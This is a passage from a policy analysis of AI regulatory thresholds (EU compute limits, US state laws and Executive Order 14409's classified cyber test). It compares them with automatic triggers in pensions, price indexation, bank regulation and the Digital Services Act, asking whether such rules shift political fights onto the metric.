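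A subsidiary with no sales of its own still meets the revenue test if its affiliates earn enough. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028. Even a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if its largest model used only 5 × 10^25 operations.

Revenue is easier to verify than training compute, since companies already keep accounts. It also indicates whether a developer can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff. But it is a poorer guide to danger, because a developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. The revenue test also does not cover the small but dangerous models that Newsom described in his veto message.

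A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably pay for a risk assessment, but a young company may lack the staff to do one.

### Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold

The federal government meanwhile chose a trigger based on cyber capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

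The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

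This trigger is much less automatic than the 10^26 threshold. Under the state laws, a developer can add up its operations and work out whether the law applies to it, but under the order it has to submit a model and wait for an official's answer. It also cannot reliably predict that answer before training, because it knows neither the test nor the passing score.

The reported dispute over the order concerned how long the government would have access. The White House planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but withdrew it amid concerns from the president and opposition from technology executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order set the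 period at 30. The capability threshold did not exist yet, so companies had no threshold figure to contest.

The agencies then had to set the threshold, and they did most of that work in private. In June the law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that market participants might influence the details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was complete by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is unclassified but unpublished, and the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

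A company that sees a draft can object to it, but the public can't tell whether the three companies asked for a different threshold or whether the agencies agreed. In the EU, Microsoft's request for 10^26 is in a public register, and the Commission must publish any change to the threshold. The NSA director could change the American threshold without the public knowing.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Even if they share only the verdicts, a company that submits six models of increasing ability learns roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer with one model learns only whether that model is above or below it.

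The best argument for secrecy is that cyber tests can reveal what the government knows about attack and defence. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the columnist Reed argued that having such knowledge early could be strategically valuable and worth keeping private. A secret test is also harder to game, because developers can't train a model to score just below the cutoff. That protection against gaming matters less in a voluntary scheme, where developers can avoid review by declining to take part.

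Reed also gave the main argument against it, that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars, and that doing so here does not inspire confidence. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss important models if the criteria are too narrow, an error that outsiders cannot detect when the criteria are secret. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that giving the government a say in who gets early access could allow it to act against companies it is in conflict with.

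De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a middle course in which the government would publish a screen based on compute or capabilities but classify the tests for the models it selects. She pointed to export controls, under which the government publishes technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, but keeps its assessment methods secret. Developers would know in advance whether to expect a review, and adversaries would not learn the test questions. A screen based on compute alone, however, would again miss efficient models.

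The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance assess the models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. Independent assessment could expose technical mistakes without publishing the threshold, although the public would still have to trust the assessors.

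Congress could still bring 10^26 back into federal law. According to De Mooy, the figure appears in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for the most advanced systems.

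## Theory and comparison: do automatic triggers move the fight into the metric?

Research on pensions and social benefits has a similar idea to the claim that an automatic rule shifts the political fight to the number it uses. Since the 1980s, the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver has studied why politicians hand decisions to a formula and what they do when they dislike the result.

### Why politicians bind themselves

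Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, began with the observation that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Taking money from one group to help another can therefore lose a politician more support than it wins. Weaver concluded that politicians mainly try to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and that they will even give up discretion that would have let them claim credit for popular ones.

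Indexation, the automatic adjustment of benefits or tax brackets to inflation, seems to be an example of this. Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, noted that programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget were indexed. This was puzzling, because without indexation Congress could vote for a popular increase in social security just before an election. He examined six areas, including food stamps, the minimum wage and congressional pay, and argued that Congress's fear of blame outweighed the lost opportunities for credit. Pay is perhaps the easiest case to understand, since members of Congress whose salaries rise automatically don't have to vote themselves a raise.

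### How conflict returns to the formula

A later paper, *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver 2011), examined what happens after countries adopt rules that cut pensions or raise contributions when a pension system's finances deteriorate. In Canada, Sweden and Germany, politicians or officials clashed over the mechanism soon after someone stood to lose from it.

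Canada made its chief actuary's long-term pension projection a trigger for automatic changes. If the projection showed a shortfall and ministers could not agree on a remedy, contributions would rise to cover half of it and pensions would lose their inflation adjustment for three years. Shortly before the first report was due, the government fired the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. He said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early estimates showed contributions would need to rise by 0.1% of payroll. The government denied any connection. A consultant finished the report with assumptions that some critics considered too optimistic, and found the system over-financed by 0.1%.

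Sweden's problem was volatility. The financial crisis cut the pension system's reserve funds by more than 21% in 2008, and the formula was expected to cut pensions by about 3.3% in 2010, an election year. The five parties behind the original reform agreed to average the funds' value over three years, which spread out the cut. Tying a frontier-relative compute threshold to the growth trend, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would smooth it in a similar way.

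With an election approaching, Germany's governing coalition suspended part of the pension formula for 2008 and 2009. Pensions rose by 1.1% in 2008 instead of 0.46%. Ten years earlier, the Social Democrats had campaigned against the previous government's "demographic factor", which lowered pensions as people lived longer, and they abolished it after taking office. In 2004 they introduced a comparable mechanism, calculated differently, called the "sustainability factor".

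Weaver thought a full reversal was most likely when a party that never supported the mechanism takes power. He saw gradual erosion as the more common danger, especially when the losses were large or an election was close. People have little reason to oppose a mechanism that never takes effect, like Canada's in the years after the Dussault affair. *Social Security on Auto-Pilot*, which Weaver wrote with the economist Barry Bosworth, adds Italy to the comparison and counts Canada and Sweden as the relatively successful cases. It extends Weaver's argument but is not an independent test of it, because he co-wrote it.

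### The price index as a battleground

American disputes over the consumer price index (CPI) come closer to the compute case, because they are about how to measure something. In December 1996 an official commission reported that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Congress used the index to adjust social security and tax brackets, so correcting it would have cut benefits and raised taxes. Brookings' *The Politics of Immaculate Conception* (1997) put the effect on the budget at $150 billion in the tenth year, and argued that the correction attracted Congress because it would reduce spending without anyone having to vote for a cut.

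For a retiree, the reduction would have compounded:

(1 − 0.011)^20 ≈ 0.80

After 20 years the benefit would be about a fifth lower than under the old index. (Brookings gives 25%, which is roughly the increase needed to get back to the old level.) The commission attributed 0.5 points of the error to technical flaws in the index and 0.6 to improvements in the quality of goods that it thought statisticians had missed. Brookings accepted the technical flaws but found little evidence for the second figure. More than half of the proposed cut therefore depended on a judgement about quality improvements that nobody could measure precisely.

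The argument has continued in much the same way. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, calculated that six federal programmes had paid out $5.6 trillion more since 1975 than inflation required. It asked policymakers to switch to two existing indexes, which would remove a little less than half of the yearly overpayment. The think tank was presenting a demand for lower spending as a choice of index.

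Opponents sometimes attack the whole instrument rather than its formula. Reason (1983), a magazine that supported indexing tax brackets, reported that congressional leaders of both parties wanted to repeal indexing before it took effect. House Speaker Tip O'Neill called it a "time bomb". They failed, and indexing began in 1985. In 2017 Congress kept it but switched to an index that usually rises more slowly, so taxpayers reach higher brackets sooner.

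People can also stop noticing conflict over a measure. Grewal, Reddy and Shah (2026) write in *The Hidden Politics of ‘Affordability’* that capital and labour fought over cost-of-living measures for much of the twentieth century, yet people now widely regard constructing them as a neutral, technical task. The choice of goods and their weights still affects who gains and who loses, so a lack of debate about a counting rule is poor evidence that the rule has no such effect.

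### Testing the claim on compute

If automatic rules shift the political fight to the metric, we would expect companies and governments that want relief to ask for a different threshold, argue about what counts towards it, and put pressure on the body that can update it. We would also expect that body to tend to delay, because any decision will disappoint somebody. The claim would be weaker if opponents mostly attacked the whole rule, or if officials could update the threshold without a dispute.

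| Test | EU threshold (10^25) | Executive Order 14110 (10^26) | State laws (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands for a new number | Yes: Microsoft sought 10^26 | Almost none: critics wanted another metric or no rule | Not for compute; the revenue line rose fivefold in California |
| Disputes over counting | Yes: synthetic data and the one-third rule | Some: trade groups wanted a common method | Little on record |
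| Pressure on whoever may update | Yes: France and Germany reportedly sought an increase | Weak: comments mostly concerned the reporting burden | Yes: California's Attorney General lost the power to adjust definitions |
| Delay by that body | Yes: a review since 2025, but no update | Untested: the order lasted under 15 months | Too early: California's first review is due in 2027 |
| Attacks on the whole instrument | Yes, before adoption: the French, German and Italian paper | Yes, successfully: the revocation | Yes: the veto of SB 1047 |
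| Uncontested changes | None to the threshold | None | New York and Illinois adopted 10^26 with no recorded fight over it |

The entries for France and Germany are the most informative, because both countries reportedly shifted their focus from the rule itself to its compute threshold once the Act became law. Delay is the weakest test, since public bodies are slow for many reasons.

The American order fails most of the tests, but Weaver's later work helps to explain why. The order's threshold lay above nearly every existing model, so like the Canadian mechanism it hurt hardly anyone. Then a party that had never supported the order took power. A better version of the claim would therefore be that opponents turn to the number when it already affects them, when repeal is difficult, and when somebody can change the number more easily than the law. All three conditions held in the EU by 2025,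 and none held for long under the order. Since these conditions come partly from the same cases, they need testing on others.

It is harder to tell whether the state laws fit the claim. California's legislators bargained over revenue, audits and penalties, and left the 10^26 compute threshold unchanged. The revenue line may have been the number that mattered, because it decided which developers carried the heavier duties. But if every argument about whom a law covers counts as an argument about its metric, no evidence could contradict the claim.

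### Rival explanations

Much of the European dispute could have arisen because training runs kept growing after 2023 and the threshold became outdated. Erben and colleagues, who had no commercial interest to defend, also recommended a threshold of 10^26. But this does not explain why France and Germany opposed duties on models before there was a threshold. Nor does it explain why Microsoft wanted to exclude synthetic data from the compute count, which would have lowered some developers' totals in any year.

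Industrial policy explains those two governments better. They wanted to protect domestic developers in 2023 and, by MLex's account, still did in 2025. This explanation is compatible with the claim about metrics, which concerns where a government seeks relief, not why it wants it. But the governments could have chosen their target simply because a delegated act is easier to obtain than new legislation.

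The Act's rules for high-risk systems are a useful comparison because they depend mainly on what a system is used for and have no compute threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that in July 2026 legislators postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also clarified that functions used solely for convenience or quality control are not "safety components". They did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

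Companies covered by the high-risk rules obtained more time and a clearer definition, although no number was involved. This weakens the claim considerably, because any legal boundary, automatic or not, may lead to a dispute over definitions. A numerical threshold adds precision, so a developer can calculate how much it would gain from a move from 10^25 to 10^26. That is harder to do for a change in the definition of "safety component".

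A change of government is enough to explain the revocation of the American order. Trump had promised to cancel it before anyone had experience with the quarterly reports, and its threshold played no visible part in his decision. As in the German pension case, a new trigger later replaced the old one. In 2026 Trump signed an order that created a trigger based on classified tests of cyber capabilities. But developers can decline to take part in his scheme, whereas both German formulas were binding.

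### Did officials choose a number to avoid blame?

No published draft, recital or official statement on either threshold shows that officials chose a number to avoid blame. The Commission's stated aim was to capture the frontier models of the time, and the White House never explained its figure. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* describes the European threshold as infrastructure policy disguised as a technical parameter, but that is a commentator's interpretation, not evidence of what officials intended.

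There is also little evidence that legal certainty was the motive. Recital 97 gives legal certainty as a reason for defining general-purpose models clearly, but it does not mention 10^25. Microsoft and several lawyers valued a numerical test because companies could predict its result, and officials may have agreed. In 2023 Parliament insisted on putting the criteria in the Act, which suggests another motive, to keep an important decision away from the Commission.

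The lack of a document does not rule out blame avoidance, because a politician who wants to escape blame is unlikely to write that down. Weaver describes how governments hide painful pension changes in formulas that few voters understand. But the design of the compute thresholds fits this motive poorly. Indexation spares politicians from visible decisions that affect millions of voters, while the thresholds apply to a small number of companies. The Commission also kept discretion over models on both sides of the threshold, so it could hardly blame the formula if a model it had declined to designate caused a disaster.

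Blame avoidance more plausibly explains the later delay. Before 1985, inflation pushed American taxpayers into higher brackets although Congress had not voted to raise their taxes. A fixed 10^25 threshold similarly brings more developers under the rules as training runs grow, and it spares the Commission from publicly choosing between lighter and stricter rules. Uncertainty about the right number would produce the same delay, and only internal papers would let researchers distinguish the two explanations.

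Weaver distinguishes "fail-safes", which change something by default unless politicians act, as in Canada, from "alarm bells", which only draw attention to a problem. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but nothing happens if it does not. If the Act had raised the threshold automatically whenever the Commission missed a deadline, delay would have helped the companies that wanted relief, and supporters of broad coverage would have had to lobby instead.

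### Banks with $50 billion in assets

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, imposed stricter standards on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for an orderly wind-down. Total assets were a proxy for the damage a bank's failure could do, much as training compute is a proxy for capability. A council of regulators could also designate other financial companies individually for these standards, whatever their size.

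Regional banks complained that the threshold treated ordinary lenders like Wall Street firms. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise it. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the threshold. Others tried to weaken the law's requirements. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have let banks with enough capital avoid many of them, but the Senate did not pass it.

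The law Congress passed in May 2018 raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets. Banks with less than $100 billion left the stricter regime at once. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion followed 18 months later, except where the Federal Reserve chose to keep standards in place.

Inflation explains very little of that increase. US consumer prices rose by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified a threshold of about $58 billion. The rest of the increase came from a decision to regulate fewer banks. With compute, it is much harder to separate updating an outdated threshold from loosening the rules, because training runs grow so much faster than prices. A company that wants weaker rules can therefore present its request as a routine update far more convincingly than a bank could.

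Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one. It failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the lighter standards adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision. The Fed had kept the legal power to treat such banks more strictly. The EU would run the same risk if it raised its threshold to 10^26 and relied on designation for the models in between, because those models would escape the stricter rules unless the AI Office designated them.

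The comparison has limits. Banks report their assets in audited accounts, so the dispute was almost entirely about where to set the threshold rather than how to measure assets. Changing it took an Act of Congress, which came after eight years of argument. The Commission needs only a delegated act to change the EU's compute threshold, but has not done so.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The argument over the EU's Digital Services Act went almost entirely the other way. The Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about 10% of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the figure to keep it at 10%. Companies have little to gain from asking for a different number, because the law ties it to the population, which changes slowly.

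Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, disputed how its users were counted. It sells its own stock and also lets other businesses sell through its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Digital Services Act. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users but calculated that only about 31 million should count. The Commission used the larger figure and designated Zalando as a very large platform in April 2023.

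Zalando sued two months later. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for the Commission. Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to presume that all of them had. The company said it would appeal.

The Commission resolved a similar doubt about publicly accessible synthetic data in the developer's favour by leaving the data out of the count, whereas in Zalando's case the doubt was resolved against the company. A rule on missing information can therefore matter as much as the threshold, especially for a company whose total is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

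User numbers are known later than training compute. A company can eventually leave the Digital Services Act regime if its user numbers fall, whereas the compute total for a given model never falls. User numbers also measure the reach of a service, which that law is meant to control, more closely than compute measures the danger of a model.

Some platforms challenged the underlying rules or procedure rather than the count. Amazon asked the General Court to annul its designation under the Digital Services Act, arguing that the Act's rule for large platforms was unlawful, and lost in November 2025. In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won the annulment of decisions setting the yearly fees that the Commission charges large platforms according to their user numbers. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act. The Commission has put its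 method for counting training compute in guidelines, which Parliament and the Council cannot block. A developer that lost a dispute over its compute total could try a similar argument, although the guidelines, unlike the fee decisions, are not binding.
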